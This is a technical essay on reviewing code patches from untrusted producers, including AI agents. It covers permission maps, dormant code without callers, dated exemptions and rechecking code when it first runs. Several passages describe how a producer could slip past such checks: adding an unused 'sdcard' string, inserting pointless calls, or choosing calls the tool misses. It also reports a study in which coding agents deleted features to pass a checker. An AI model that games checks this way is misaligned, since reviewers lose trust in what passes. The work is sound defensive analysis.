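| `os.remove(path)` or `shutil.rmtree(path)` | Delete files |
| `subprocess.run(command)` | Depends on the command |
| `getattr(os, name)(path)` | Depends on the name |

*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes a map like this for Android 2.2, which had 134 permissions. The official documentation gave the requirements for only 78 methods, and six of those were wrong. The researchers modified Android to log every permission check, then called 85% of its methods using automatically generated tests. They confirmed each entry by running tests with and without the permission. The finished map covered 1,259 methods.

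Their tool, Stowaway, searched an app for operations listed in the map and compared the permissions those operations needed with the ones the app requested. About a third of 940 apps requested at least one permission they didn't need. More than half of those apps had only one extra, and 6% had more than four. The researchers concluded that most developers were trying to ask for the right permissions and that poor documentation misled them.

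Stowaway's developers also checked 40 apps by hand. The tool had reported 42 unnecessary permissions in these apps, but three of them (7%) were in use. Two of the apps used the permission through a shell command, which Stowaway didn't examine. The third displayed a web page that asked for the user's location. These errors are like those caused by a missing edge, since the operation happens outside the code that the tool analyses.

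Stowaway could also miss unused permissions. Android's permission to write to the memory card had no entry in the map, because the Linux kernel enforced it separately. Stowaway therefore treated the permission as needed if "sdcard" appeared anywhere in an app's strings. This is a sensible way to avoid accusing honest developers, but a producer could make the permission look needed by adding one unused string containing "sdcard".

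Stowaway looked for operations anywhere in an app. A patch check must count only those in reachable functions. Otherwise, a producer could justify an unused permission by putting `os.remove` in `ledger_v2`, which has no callers. The map should also record when an operation accepts more than one permission. Many Android methods accept either approximate or precise location, so an app that requests precise location may appear to need it when approximate location would be enough.

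A more recent study, *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (Liao and Xing, 2026), examined 9,875 Android apps with at least 10 million downloads each and found at least one sign of unnecessary data handling in 7,548 of them (76.4%). Requesting unneeded permissions was only one of the signs, so the figure doesn't show how many apps still do it. Permission maps also go out of date as platforms change, and *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) calls for better ones for Android 8 and later.

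Liao and Xing also asked three AI models and the coding tool Cursor to write code for 30 Android tasks. Each produced between 46 and 59 instances of risky data handling, which includes unnecessary permissions and problems such as logging private data. When the researchers added their coding guidelines to the request, the number fell to zero. A project should therefore give its permission rule to an AI producer in advance. This could prevent many honest mistakes, but it would not stop a producer that ignores the rule.

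### Permissions for features that don't exist yet

Google's *Program Policies* for the Chrome Web Store, which distributes browser extensions, require an extension to request the narrowest permissions that its features need. A developer may not "future proof" an extension by requesting a permission for a feature that they haven't yet implemented. Apple's rule on dormant features lets a developer disclose a feature and show it to reviewers, but a developer can't show a feature that doesn't exist. In July, Walton (2026) announced in *Chrome Web Store policy updates* that the data an extension collects must also be strictly necessary for its stated purpose.

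It makes sense to be stricter about permissions than about functions, because a function normally does nothing until something calls it, while a permission takes effect as soon as the platform grants it, often for the whole program. If the invoicing service can delete files, an attacker who exploits a fault in any part of it may be able to delete them too. Waiting does little harm, because a later patch can request the permission together with the code that needs it.

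### Reports of unused access

Cloud platforms can compare a program's permissions with what it did. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, keeps a log of account activity. According to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*, its analyser uses the last 90 days of that log to find unused roles (sets of permissions that a program or person can take on), access keys, passwords and individual permissions. The analyser repeats this every 24 hours and can propose a replacement policy containing only the permissions in use.

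These reports avoid the problem of computed names, because the log records an operation regardless of how the program chose it. But like other production records, they have no history for a new permission and can miss rare uses. AWS also closes a report automatically once the permission is used, so a producer could close one by performing a single harmless operation.

At launch, AWS's analyser could report unused individual actions for only 200 services (InfoQ, 2023). For the rest, it could report only whether a program had used the service at all, so it would miss an unused delete permission if the program read from the service every day.

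The reports are most useful after a project has accepted a permission. The project can check the log 90 days later and withdraw the permission if the expected operations haven't happened.

### Deciding on the file-deletion permission

No reachable function in the invoicing service deletes a file, so the check should reject the permission to delete files. If the producer replies that `ledger_v2` will need it after the next patch, an exemption with an end date may be reasonable for the function, but the check should still reject the permission until the code that uses it is added.

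If the producer claims that the service already deletes files through a shell command or a computed name, the project can test this by running the service from an approved entry point, first with the permission and then without it. If the deletion works with the permission but fails with a permission error without it, the map is missing a real use.

A producer can also add code just to use a permission, for example by having `parse_line` create a temporary file and delete it. That would satisfy both the map and the test, so the approver should ask which files the service needs to delete and limit the permission to those. If the accountants want uploaded invoices deleted after 30 days, the service needs to delete files only in the upload folder.

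## Legitimate code that has no caller yet

`ledger_v2` is the only item in the invoicing patch that still needs a decision. Nothing calls it, so a better analysis wouldn't find a call. The producer says the next patch will add one. If that is true, refusing `ledger_v2` is a false alarm, but a different kind from refusing `refund_hook`, which the service already runs.

| | False alarm about code in use | False alarm about code that is unused for a good reason |
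|---|---|---|
| Example | `refund_hook` | `ledger_v2` |
| What the check got wrong | The call graph lacks an edge | Nothing, since no call exists |
| What the producer can offer | A chain of calls, or a run that the project can repeat | A reason and a date |
| What reduces these refusals | A better call graph, or simpler code | Permission from someone other than the producer |

A project should count false alarms about code in use separately from rejections of legitimate code that has no caller yet. A perfect call graph would eliminate the false alarms, but the check would still reject `ledger_v2`. If the project used exemptions for both, the list would fill up with functions that run every day, and nobody could tell from it which code is dormant.

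You can often find out whether a function is in use by deleting it and running the tests that enter through approved entry points. For example, if refunds stop working after `refund_hook` is deleted, it was in use. If the test results don't change, the function is probably unused, although the tests may not cover it.

### Good reasons for having no caller

The most common reason for legitimate code to have no caller is probably that a developer has split a large change into small patches. Someone replacing a payment ledger might submit the new record format first, then the functions that write it, and finally the code that switches the service to the new ledger. Each patch is easier to review than the whole change would be, but the early ones add functions that nothing calls yet.

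Developers also write interfaces before the code behind them, so that two teams can work at the same time. A method declared in a Java interface usually has no body, so it adds no dormant code, and the checker can accept any declaration without a body. A class may also have to define every method of an interface, including some that the program never calls. Munich Re's developers gave this as one reason for their unused methods. The producer can give these uncalled methods a body that only raises an error, which the checker can also recognise.

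Migration code converts existing data when a program changes its format. It runs once, possibly months after it is added, and is useless afterwards. *Is Static Analysis Able to Identify Unnecessary Source Code?* (Haas, Niedermayr and colleagues, 2019) describes a team in which some developers wanted to delete such code because the migrations had finished, while others wanted to keep it to avoid any risk. If the team had agreed on an end date when it added the code, it would have known when to delete it.

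Emergency tools, such as a script that rebuilds account balances after a disk fails, may never run. But an operator would start the script by hand, so it is an entry point. It belongs on the approved list and doesn't need an exemption.

Generated code comes from a tool that reads a description and writes the functions. The tool might write both a reader and a writer for every type of message, even if the service only reads some of them. Deleting the unused writers achieves little, because the next run of the tool restores them. The eBPF verifier similarly disables a compiler's dead instructions instead of rejecting the program. For source code, a comment that marks a file as generated is not enough, so the project should run the generator itself and compare the output with the patch. If they match, the producer controlled the functions only through the description, which is usually short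 enough to review.

Developers often have weaker reasons than these. Romano and colleagues interviewed six software professionals with four to ten years of experience. One maintained a program for a manufacturer's televisions. While adapting it to the 2014 and 2015 models, the developer also wrote code for the 2016 models, expecting to need it the following year. Another keeps unused getters and setters, which are short methods that read or change a single value, because "they may come in handy in the future".

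Neither is a good reason to accept code from an untrusted producer. The television code was a guess about products that didn't exist yet, and the developer could have written it a year later with better information. The case for accepting `ledger_v2` is stronger because its producer can name the patch that will call it.

### How often a caller arrives

Researchers ran Dead Code Finder on 1,587 commits from 23 open-source Java desktop applications. On average, 89.5% of an application's unused methods had been unused since they were created, and the lowest figure for any application was 66.7%. The rest became unused later. Checking incoming patches could therefore find most unused methods.

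What happened to them afterwards varied a great deal:

| Application | Unused methods over its history | Unused from creation | Later gained a use | Removed | Still unused at the last commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JDM | 17 | 100% | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| SMV APP | 183 | 77% | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| JavaAppBuilder | 369 | 72% | 52% | 12% | 36% |
| Density Converter | 288 | 95% | 13% | 58% | 30% |
| bitbox | 210 | 98% | 3% | 4% | 93% |
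| JavaANPR | 237 | 99.6% | 1% | 68% | 31% |
| Metis Dictionary | 143 | 100% | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Average of all 23 | – | 90% | 20% | 39% | 41% |

The researchers concluded that developers rarely bring unused methods into use. That is fair for most of these applications, since the median share of unused methods that gained a use was 13%, and in seven applications none did. But pooling the applications gives about 3,050 unused methods, of which roughly 650 gained a use, 1,270 were removed, and the rest were still unused when the record ended. The 650 are about one in five, which is a lot of legitimate code for a check to refuse. Among the methods whose fate is known, about a third gained a use.

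A new project would have particular trouble with the rule. SMV APP and Desktop Weather Widget each had an early version in which at least 94% of the methods were unused. Their developers had apparently written most of the program before connecting it. A reachability rule applied from the first commit would have blocked nearly everything, so it makes sense to introduce the rule once the program runs.

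Unused methods that gain a caller tend to gain it early. In five applications, these methods had gone unused for significantly fewer commits than the methods that developers removed, and no application showed a significant difference in the other direction. Romano and colleagues found similar short bursts of unused methods in the histories of other Java programs. One program, InvApp, went from no unused methods to 60 in a single version and back to none in the next. The count alone doesn't show whether developers added callers for those methods or deleted them.

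These figures probably overstate how much legitimate code a patch check would reject, because a patch can contain several commits. A method and a caller added two commits later may reach the project in the same patch. Dead Code Finder also misses most reflective calls, so some of the "unused" methods were in use. The researchers tracked each method by its class, name and parameters, so renaming an unused method looks like removing one and creating another. The applications were also small, with at most 786 methods.

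### What developers think of the code that tools flag

Haas and colleagues built a tool that looks for unnecessary code without checking whether anything calls the code. It recommends files that have not changed recently and that few other files depend on. In interviews, 25 developers from five Java projects reviewed 50 recommendations and confirmed that 17 (34%) contained unnecessary code. They deleted the code in 20% of the recommendations shortly afterwards.

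The developers of Mockito, a testing library, agreed with 60% of the recommendations. The developers of Jenkins, an automation server, agreed with none, because thousands of plugins extend Jenkins and even its core developers can't tell what those plugins use. Libraries with outside users have the same difficulty.

Haas and colleagues also ran a conventional detector, UCDetector, on the 241 classes in these recommendations. It reports classes that are referenced only by tests or not at all. It flagged 76 classes, but the developers considered 52 (68%) of these necessary. The researchers then traced references by hand, including dynamically loaded classes, and found that all 52 were reachable.

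The sample leaves out most scaffolding, because the tool picked files that had gone unchanged for a long time and scaffolding is usually new. The result is therefore weak evidence that a project should fix its call graph before worrying about scaffolding. Haas and colleagues also list unfinished features, not yet connected to the program, among the causes of their tool's mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero necessary but unreachable classes.

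The same check found 18 reachable classes that the developers considered unnecessary. A reachability rule would accept them because it tests only whether code can run.

For code written by AI agents, the closest evidence is about deletion during review. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) tracked the methods added in 1,664 merged Python patches written by agents. The patches added 12,343 methods, an average of 7.4 per patch, and developers deleted 323 of them (2.6%) before merging. Three-quarters of the patches were merged unrevised. In the 397 that changed, developers deleted 9.9% of the added methods.

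These figures don't measure unused code. A reviewer may delete a method that has a caller because the requirements changed or because an existing function does the same job, and a method can survive review without any caller. Watanabe and colleagues didn't record callers. The low figure of 2.6% might mean that agents add little surplus code or that reviewers let most of it through.

They also tried to predict which methods developers would delete. Their model used 23 features of each method, such as its length and the number of words in its name. It found 82.5% of the deleted methods, but only about one in 20 of the methods it flagged had been deleted. GPT-4o, an older language model, received only each method's source code and found 2.6% of the deleted methods. It predicted that one method would survive because the code was readable and followed good practice, but the developers deleted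 it. Whether a program needs a function depends on the rest of the program, so a reviewer who sees only the function's body can't tell either.

### A week of refusals

Suppose a project receives 100 patches a week from AI agents. At 7.4 methods each, they add 740 methods. If 10% of these have no caller, that makes 74 a week. The 10% is a guess, but it is close to the median of 12% unused methods that Romano and colleagues found in their survey of 35 finished applications.

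A detector with Dead Code Finder's 84% precision and 87% recall would find 0.87 × 74 ≈ 64 of the unused methods and miss about 10. Since those 64 make up 84% of what it flags, it would flag 64.4 / 0.84 ≈ 77 methods in total, including about 12 that are in use.

How many of the other refusals are also false alarms depends on how much of the unused code has a good reason to be there:

| Share of unused methods with a good reason | Refusals of code in use | Refusals of code unused for a good reason | False alarms as a share of all 77 refusals |
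|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 16% |
| 20% | 12 | 13 | 33% |
| 50% | 12 | 32 | 58% |
| 80% | 12 | 52 | 83% |

If new code counts as having a good reason to lack a caller only if it gains one later, the Java histories suggest roughly the 20% row. A team that splits all its work into small patches could easily be in the 50% row.

Google's published standard for automated checks in code review is that developers should consider fewer than 10% of a check's reports not worth acting on. For checks that stop code from compiling, the limit is close to zero. Google counts any report that developers choose not to act on as a false alarm, even if it is technically correct, so refusals of good scaffolding count too. Every row of the table exceeds the 10% limit, and the near-zero limit is the closer comparison, because a patch check that refuses code is more like a compiler error than a review comment.

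The comparison is a little unfair to the patch check, because a comment in code review takes a person's time, while a refusal goes to the producer first. If the producer is an AI model, it can answer many refusals itself by supplying a chain of calls or adding the missing caller. The limit should therefore apply only to the refusals that reach a person. If all 77 did, and each took ten minutes, they would take nearly 13 hours a week.

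The estimate could be too high or too low. The average of 7.4 includes test methods, which the check would handle separately, so there may be fewer than 740 methods to check. But if the detector wrongly flags about 3% of the methods in use, as in the earlier calculation, it would raise 21 false alarms about them instead of 12.

### Ways to handle code that is waiting for its caller

**Judging a series of patches as one** keeps the small patches and still brings the function and its caller together. It works like this:

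1. The producer submits all the patches at once, in order.
2. The checker applies them all and builds the call graph of the final version.
3. Every item that any of the patches adds, and that is still there at the end, has to satisfy the rule.
4. The project accepts the whole series or none of it.

The last step is essential because if the project accepted each patch as soon as it was reviewed, a producer could get the early patches in and then withdraw the one with the caller. The checker can also help reviewers by showing a function's body next to its first call, even when the two are in different patches.

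A patch series can be too long for a reviewer to read as a whole. Five patches of average size add 37 methods, which a reviewer can read together, but 50 add 370. The project should limit the size of a series and ask for larger work in stages that each do something useful.

The Linux kernel's guide to posting patches gives another reason for connecting code early. When something breaks, developers often search the history for the first version with the fault. If a series adds a lot of unused code and its last patch turns everything on, the search ends at the last patch, even if the mistake is in an earlier one. The guide therefore advises developers to make new code active immediately when they can.

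**A dated exemption** is for code whose caller can't arrive in the same series, for example because another team is writing it. This is the set X in the formal rule. The record might look like this:

```
ledger_v2:
  reason: payment handler will call it after the database upgrade
  expected_caller: invoices.payments:record_payment
  owner: payments team
  body_hash: 9f3c71e2
  expires: 2026-11-20
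```

Someone other than the producer must approve the record. The hash is a short value computed from the function's text, so any edit changes it and ends the exemption. Otherwise, a producer could get an exemption for a harmless function and then rewrite it. When the date passes, the checker should propose deleting the function, and the owner should need a new approval to extend the date. The function also needs another review when its first caller is added, because the exemption let it in without a caller.

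The number of open exemptions depends on how long each one lasts. If 13 methods a week need one, as in the 20% row, and each exemption lasts four weeks, about 52 will be open at any time. If each lasted six months, about 340 would be open, and nobody would keep track of them. The evidence that callers tend to come early supports short expiry dates.

A project can also **keep the code out of the shipped build** by putting it in a directory that the release process excludes. An attacker who exploits another fault in the shipped program then can't redirect execution into that code. This suits experiments and generated code that nobody needs yet.

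It helps with the two-patch problem only if the checker treats moving code into the build as adding it. Git can display a moved file as a rename, with only the lines that differ. A reviewer would then see almost none of the code, so the checker should display the whole file. A patch that changes which directories the release includes needs the same treatment, since one line could bring in hundreds of functions.

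**Refusing the code** is the simplest option. The producer keeps the function on a separate branch until the caller is ready. This can be a burden for human developers, because the branch becomes harder to merge as the main program changes. An AI model can more easily update the function or write it again.

| Option | When reviewers see the function and its caller together | Main weakness | Best suited to |
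|---|---|---|---|
| Series of patches | Before the project accepts either | A long series is hard to read | Work that one producer has split up |
| Dated exemption | When the caller arrives, if the project reviews the function again | The program contains dormant code until then | Migrations and work that depends on another team |
| Outside the shipped build | When a patch moves the function into the build | A small change to the build settings can bring it in | Experiments and unused generated code |
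| Refusal | When the producer submits both | Honest developers have to maintain separate branches | Code that somebody wrote just in case |

For `ledger_v2`, the project should refuse the function as submitted and ask for the patch that calls it. If the producer has already written that patch, it can submit the two as a series, and the chain of calls from the payment handler serves as the certificate. If it hasn't, it loses little by holding the function back. An exemption is reasonable only if someone else confirms that the caller has to wait, for example because the operations team has scheduled a database upgrade. The exemption should end a week or two after the upgrade.

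### What AI agents do when a checker refuses their work

After a refusal, an agent can pass the check by either connecting the function or deleting it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often agents choose deletion, using 25 patches to ten open-source projects, with 31 planted defects in total. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, such as which parts of the program may import others. None involved code without a caller, so the results apply to reachability checks only by analogy.

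Claude Code worked on each patch five times with each of three models. In one arrangement, the agent reviewed the patch and fixed whatever problems it found. In the other, it received reports from a commercial checker, CodeAssure, that located each defect and stated what a repair should achieve. CodeAssure also reports when an agent has removed a file that the patch added, and Wynter repeated the second arrangement with that feature off. The table gives the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent got rid of the defect by removing the new feature:

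| Model | Agent alone | With the checker, deletion reports off | With the checker, deletion reports on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The checker's deletion reports accounted for most of the improvement, while its other reports did little to stop the small and medium models from deleting features. With deletion reports on, the small model produced a repair that compiled and kept the feature in 69% of runs, the medium model in 90% and the large model in 93%. The agents working alone did so in 26%, 46% and 45% of runs.

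Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure, and the two arrangements gave the agents different instructions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The agents also had no compiler and couldn't run tests. The comparison of results with and without deletion reports is more reliable because everything else stayed the same.

When a reachability check refuses new code, deleting that code is often the right response. If nobody needs `tax_table` and `tax_row`, the agent should remove them. But a false alarm about `refund_hook` might lead the agent to delete that too, and refunds would stop working. The agent might also delete `export_csv` when the accountants want their spreadsheet and the function only needs a handler. Tests that the maintainers wrote from requirements would catch both mistakes.

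Counting deleted files is not enough to detect removed behaviour. In 21 repairs to Python programs, the agent kept the file but deleted a function that validated data, which removed the behaviour the patch was supposed to add. CodeAssure's deletion reports missed these cases. A patch check already has a list of the functions in each version, so it can report any function that disappears after a refusal.

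An incomplete report can also lead an agent to fix less than it would have without one. One patch broke four calls to the same function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku repaired that call and stopped, although it had repaired the whole defect every time without the checker. A reachability check should therefore list every new function it can't reach, not just the first one it finds.

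The study gives some reason to doubt that an AI producer will object to a false alarm. Wynter included five patches with no planted defect and had GitHub Copilot review them. After reading its comments, both models in this test edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. Some of the comments may have been worthwhile, but an agent this ready to act on them might well delete or rewrite a working function that a checker wrongly flagged as unused.

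The refusal should tell the agent that the function may be in use and list the acceptable responses: a chain of calls, a patch that adds the caller, a request for an exemption, or deletion if the task doesn't need the function. An agent might still add a pointless call to satisfy the check, for example by running `ledger_v2` at start-up and ignoring the result. Wynter's experiment didn't test for this. For any call that first appears after a refusal, a reviewer should check what the program does with the result.

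## What a pass does not show, and rechecking code at its first use

Suppose the producer resubmits `ledger_v2` with a call from the payment handler, and the patch passes. The pass shows that a chain of calls leads from an entry point to the function. It doesn't show whether the program will ever follow that chain, or what else the function does when it runs. It also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will stay the same, because new data can change it without a patch. A second check, made when old code is first used, covers some of these gaps.

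### Conditions that never hold

A call inside an `if` adds an edge to the call graph even when the condition is always false. No tool will find every such spurious edge, because no algorithm can decide exactly which code a program can run.

Many paths that can never run are easy to find. *Computing Maximum Fixed Point Solutions over Feasible Paths in Data Flow Analyses* (2022) describes a method by Bodik for finding paths on which two conditions contradict each other, or a condition contradicts an earlier assignment. For example, if the program can reach a line only when `b` is greater than 1, and that line tests whether `b` is 1 or less, the test always fails. The method looks at the paths leading to each branch and rules out those on which the branch's condition is already known to be false.

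For harder conditions, a tool can turn everything along a path into a logical formula and ask a solver whether any input satisfies it. *RepoAudit* (2025), which presents an AI system for auditing code, says this is slow and often fails because there are too many paths, and because loops, pointers and text operations are hard to express as formulas. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped the irrelevant statements in a function and found that two of its conditions couldn't both hold. In *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025), ordinary analysis picks out the conditions that determine whether execution can get through a function, and a language model estimates the possible values of their variables.

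It is easier for a patch check to ask for an input that makes the branch run. *Towards Bounded Infeasible Code Detection* (2012) describes a search that generates test cases for every statement it can reach within a limited number of loop repetitions. The project can rerun each test to confirm that the statement is reachable. A statement without a test is only suspected of being unreachable, because more repetitions might reach it.

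#### What DCE-LLM found

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DCE-LLM*, trained language models to find dead code, including code behind conditions that never hold. Their system works in three steps:

1. A small model, CodeBERT, classifies a piece of code as normal, unused or unreachable.
2. The system removes each line in turn, or blanks out the condition if the line contains one, and runs CodeBERT again. If the code now looks less likely to be dead, that line is a suspect.
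3. A larger model, trained for this task, receives the suspect lines, makes the final decision, explains it and suggests a repair.

The dataset has 19,639 labelled samples in Java and Python, taken from answers that people submitted to programming websites. Of these, 12,628 are normal, 4,495 contain unused code and 2,516 contain unreachable code. The researchers made the unreachable samples by inserting blocks into real programs. They used 62 patterns, 32 for training and 30 only for testing.

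| Method | Recall for unreachable code | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| DCE-LLM | 95.85% | 97.47% |
| GPT-4o | 82.99% | 52.08% |
| Qwen-2.5-coder-32B | 80.50% | 74.90% |
| Programmers' editors (IDEs) | 5.98% | 100% (assumed) |

DCE-LLM's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.65%. CodeBERT alone scored 96.60%, so the larger model added little to detection here and was useful mainly for its explanations and repairs. On 275 files in Go, a language not in the training data, the full system still found 90% of the unreachable samples.

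The most useful result for a project setting up a check is probably that a clean report from an ordinary editor is almost no evidence that a condition can hold.

The other figures need more care. CodeBERT reads at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, which many programs exceed, and the system looks for dead lines rather than dead methods. Chen and colleagues also say it doesn't find all dead code. The models it beat date from 2024 or earlier, so we can infer little about current models from the comparison. The test measures how well the system recognises blocks that the researchers inserted. It didn't include an untrusted producer, who could rewrite code until the detector accepted it.

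#### Conditions that hold only rarely

A branch can be dormant because it runs only on a certain date, for an unusual customer or on a value that no test supplies. Every method above will correctly show that such a branch can run.

*Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) deals with this problem in programs that control industrial machinery. Somebody first states a property the program must always keep, for example that each control cycle finishes. The verifier then tries to prove that the property holds however many cycles the program runs. If the property fails, the verifier can return the shortest sequence of inputs that breaks it, which is the trigger. The proof covers only the kinds of harm for which somebody wrote a property. For an invoicing service, one obvious candidate is that the ledger total always equals the total of the payments received.

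### Functions that do more than their caller needs

A function with a real caller can contain code that has nothing to do with that caller. `export_csv` could write the accountants' spreadsheet correctly, pass the maintainers' test and also do something unrelated. It would still satisfy the rule, because the rule applies to whole functions and this one is in use.

Chip designers have a similar problem with higher stakes, since nobody can patch a faulty circuit after manufacture. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, proposed looking for circuitry that has no effect during the tests of a design. They called this unused circuit identification. It works as follows:

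1. List every pair of signals in the design where data flows from one to the other, directly or through other circuitry.
2. Simulate the design while it runs its verification tests, and compare the two signals in each pair, allowing for delays.
3. Drop a pair if its signals ever differ, because the circuitry between them has changed something.
4. Treat the remaining pairs as suspicious. A plain wire could replace the circuitry between them, and every test would give the same result.

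This requirement is stricter than line coverage, and its nearest equivalent in software is mutation testing. Hicks and colleagues rejected line coverage because tests can execute every line of a malicious circuit without producing its harmful output.

Their full system, BlueChip, accepts a design with suspicious circuitry but connects the two signals directly and uses the original circuitry only for comparison. If the direct connection and the original circuitry would give different values, the processor stops and passes control to software, which computes the instruction's result another way. A false alarm therefore only delays the program slightly.

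Hicks and colleagues tried this on a processor running Linux, with three attacks they had built themselves. The table shows how many suspicious pairs remained as they added tests.

| Attack | Pairs at the start | After the processor's own tests | After adding industry tests | After adding custom tests | Final pairs belonging to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 3,046 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |
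| Memory redirection | 3,098 | 110 | 94 | 46 | 8 |
| Shadow mode | 3,051 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |

BlueChip stopped all three attacks. The system continued working after two of them, but after the memory attack it kept returning to the recovery software and made no progress. The average slowdown was 0.3% from the software and 1.4% from the hardware changes.

In every case, 38 of the final pairs were legitimate circuitry. If each pair were treated as an accusation, between 83% and 97% would be wrong, but BlueChip could tolerate these mistakes because each did little harm. More tests cut the number of legitimate pairs from 102 to 38. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that later work showed malicious circuitry can get past this criterion, so the criterion is insufficient on its own.

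A software project can accept a branch that no test has run and add a guard that alerts somebody the first time the branch runs in production. For code that can do serious damage, such as code that makes payments, the guard should stop the operation until a person has looked at it.

### Behaviour that changes without a patch

Google had a worldwide outage in June 2025 because new data activated code that had never run. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), on the status page of Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes the same explanation.

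On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether requests to its cloud services are within their limits. Google released the new code region by region, which should have exposed a fault early. But the faulty part ran only for a kind of policy that didn't exist yet. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

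Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched the feature off everywhere within 40. The largest regions took longer to recover, up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one case, because the many restarting tasks overloaded the database.

Nobody acted maliciously. A reachability check would probably have accepted the May release, since ordinary requests led to the new code. Checking later patches would not have helped either, because nobody submitted a patch in June. Google promised to roll out such data gradually in future, with time to spot problems. A project can do the same for any table or file that selects which code runs, by treating each edit as a release and trying it on a small part of the system first.

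Google also promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and said a flag would have let it catch this fault in staging. The precaution is sensible, but it creates dormant code with every change, so it works well only if someone turns each flag on soon afterwards and watches what happens.

### The newly reachable set

The original rule looks at what a patch adds. The complementary check looks at what a patch connects, including functions that have been in the program for years. Let R and G be the entry points and call graph before the patch, and R′ and G′ the same after it. The newly reachable set is:

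Reach(R′, G′) − Reach(R, G)

Someone should review every function in this set, whether or not the patch changed its text.

Suppose the project accepted `ledger_v2` under an exemption. Some weeks later, a patch adds one line to the payment handler, `ledger_v2(payment)`. The checker computes both sets of reachable functions and finds four that are only in the second:

| Function | Lines | Why nothing reached it before |
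|---|---|---|
| `ledger_v2` | 70 | It had an exemption |
| `post_entry` | 45 | Only `ledger_v2` calls it |
| `format_entry` | 30 | Only `post_entry` calls it |
| `lock_account` | 35 | An old patch removed its last caller, and `post_entry` now calls it |

These four functions together have 180 lines, so the reviewer reads 181 lines instead of one. An ordinary diff would show only the call. Rereading the patch that added `ledger_v2` wouldn't be enough either, because `lock_account` is much older and possibly nobody has read it for years.

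The set leaves out functions that were already in use, because they aren't newly reachable. But if `post_entry` calls one, that function may now receive values it never had to handle before. The checker should therefore also list calls from the set into older live code.

#### Showing the set to a reviewer

*CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a review tool that could display the set well. The tool starts with a function and puts the functions it calls underneath, instead of showing a patch file by file. In a study with seven developers, this layout helped them get an overview and decide where to go next, although seeing the same function in several places could be disorienting.

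Their tool includes only functions that the patch changes, so for the one-line patch it would show only the payment handler. Showing only the changed functions is usually enough. The researchers checked 15 well-connected patches by hand and found 110 calls where a reviewer needed to read the called function to understand the caller. In 58 of them the called function was in a different file, but it was always in the patch. One person made these judgments, on a small, selected sample. A patch that activates old code is the exception, because everything the reviewer needs is outside the patch.

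#### Errors in the two graphs

An error in either graph can hide a function from the reviewer. If the earlier graph has a spurious edge to `ledger_v2`, the function looks as if it was already in use. If the later graph lacks the new edge, the function still looks unused. It is safer to use the strict graph for the earlier version and the generous graph for the later one:

Reach(R′, generous G′) − Reach(R, strict G)

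This contains every newly reachable function if the strict graph has no spurious edges and the generous graph has no missing ones, though in practice neither graph will be perfect.

A function that only the generous graph can reach will appear in the list for every patch. To avoid this, the project can record a hash of each function a reviewer has read and leave that function out until its text changes or it gains a call in the strict graph.

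Recording calls while a program runs can fill some gaps in the later graph. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a system for finding vulnerabilities, adds calls that it observes while running a program on generated inputs. *The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis* (2019) reports that recorded calls increased the number of edges by an average of 361% in four Java projects. But the recorded calls revealed many more places that could lead to a vulnerable method in only two of the projects, and somebody had to configure each project by hand before its tests would run.

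The check needs two graphs for each patch, but the project will normally have stored the earlier one. A library upgrade takes more computation, because one changed version number can connect thousands of functions. In *Scalable Call Graph Constructor for Maven*, Keshani (2021) proposes storing a partial graph for each library and joining these graphs when needed. The method uses class hierarchy analysis, so it suits the generous graph but not the strict one.

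### Flags switched on and permissions first used

The same comparison works for a flag if the checker computes what is reachable with the flag off, ignoring the branch that the off setting rules out, and then again with it on. A checker that ignored the flag's value would miss most activations by flag. For example, Knight Capital's router could call its old Power Peg code all along, so that code would never have counted as newly reachable.

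Turning on `fast_sync` adds no functions to the reachable set, because both branches of `sync_accounts` call `send`. But it makes one new line reachable, which passes `send` the whole list of accounts instead of one account at a time. For flags, the checker should list newly reachable lines as well as functions, and show the reviewer what those lines call. It should also run whenever somebody asks to change a flag on a server, because changing a flag doesn't involve a patch that would trigger the check.

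The checker compares the permissions that reachable operations need before and after the patch. If `post_entry` deletes a temporary file, the one-line patch is the first to make the service need permission to delete files. The reviewer should see that operation and ask which files it can affect. If the project refused the permission earlier, as it should have, the patch must also request it, which makes the new ability hard to overlook. If the permission was already granted, the service would start deleting files without a new request.

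### Whether the late check makes early refusal unnecessary

If someone reviews every function when it first comes into use, refusing functions that nothing uses yet seems pointless. A project could accept `ledger_v2` without an exemption and review it when something first calls it. Honest developers would no longer have to hold back scaffolding, and reviewers would see each function together with its real caller. The later check also covers code added before the project adopted any rule, which refusing new code does not. Judging by Romano and colleagues' survey of Java applications, there could be a lot of it.

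The strongest reason to keep early refusal is that a call graph can miss edges. If it lacks the only call to a new function, the early check refuses the function, and an honest producer complains. With the late check, the same missing edge goes unnoticed, and the function starts running without being listed for review. If activations were missed at the median rate that Sui and colleagues found for Java, about 12 in every 100 would go unreviewed. An untrusted producer could avoid review much more often by choosing a kind of call that the tool is known to miss.

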